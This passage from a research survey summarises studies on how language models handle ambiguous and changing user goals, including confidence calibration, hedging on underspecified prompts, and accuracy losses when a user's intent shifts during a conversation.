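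Calibration is easier to improve when the user's next action reveals the goal. Gaus, Ilg and Haeufle (2026) predicted people's next actions in everyday activities so that an assistive device could help, in *When to Act*. Adjusting the model's confidence to match its observed accuracy cut the calibration error roughly tenfold without changing the predictions.

Some studies, including the study of "why" questions mentioned earlier, do compare models with the spread of human interpretations, but for other kinds of text. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) finds that, across 20 university free-speech policies, a model-based procedure tends to produce more disagreement about the policies that people disagree about more. Asking a model directly how ambiguous each policy was matched human disagreement much less closely. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) sets out a comparison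 between models' token probabilities and the share of people who think a text covers a given case. The human judgements in these studies come from readers, who may all misunderstand the writer.

A model's wording is a poor indicator of whether it has interpreted an ambiguous request correctly. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models' answers were wrong 52% of the time when the prompt left out what it referred to. Only 27 of 471 such answers stated an assumption or mentioned the missing context. The models hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to these prompts and 22.3% of those to complete prompts, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

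### Goals that change during a conversation

A user's goal may also emerge slowly or change. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) turns standard test problems into conversations in which this happens. By the final turn, the user always wants the original problem solved, so the original answer still applies. The paper works backwards from that turn, adding earlier ones in which the user reveals a detail late, revises one (New York becomes Brooklyn) or switches from a related task to the original one, such as from finding a restaurant to booking it.

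The tests covered nine models from OpenAI, Google, xAI, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Mistral. With two changes of each kind, every model lost 16 to 22 percentage points on school mathematics. The table shows GPT-5.5's accuracy with different kinds of change.

| Changes in the conversation | Mathematics | Database queries | Web search | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, one complete request | 99.0% | 80% | 65% | 86% |
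| Two late details | 96.0% | 76% | 46% | 80% |
| Two revised details | 97.0% | 77% | 61% | 90% |
| Two switches of task | 87.5% | 65% | 62% | 82% |
| All six changes | 80.5% | 71% | 57% | 80% |

In mathematics, late and revised details did little harm, but switching tasks did much more. In web search, late details did the most harm. The columns cover 200, 100, 100 and 50 problems, so differences of a few points may be chance, especially in software repair. Three other models fell to zero in software repair, but at least one of them, GPT-5.1, often ran out of permitted tool calls, so its zero does not measure how well it followed the user's goal.

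By the last turn, the user has given every detail, so a reader who applied the corrections would not need to ask anything. The losses come from how models use the conversation, not from missing evidence. When the researchers asked GPT-5.1 to state the user's current goal in the mathematics conversations, it was right 98% of the time after two late details and 96% after two revisions, but 82% after two switches. On database queries with two switches, restating the user's full current goal at every turn did not fully remove the loss. It raised GPT-5.5's accuracy from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% when the same request came in a single message.
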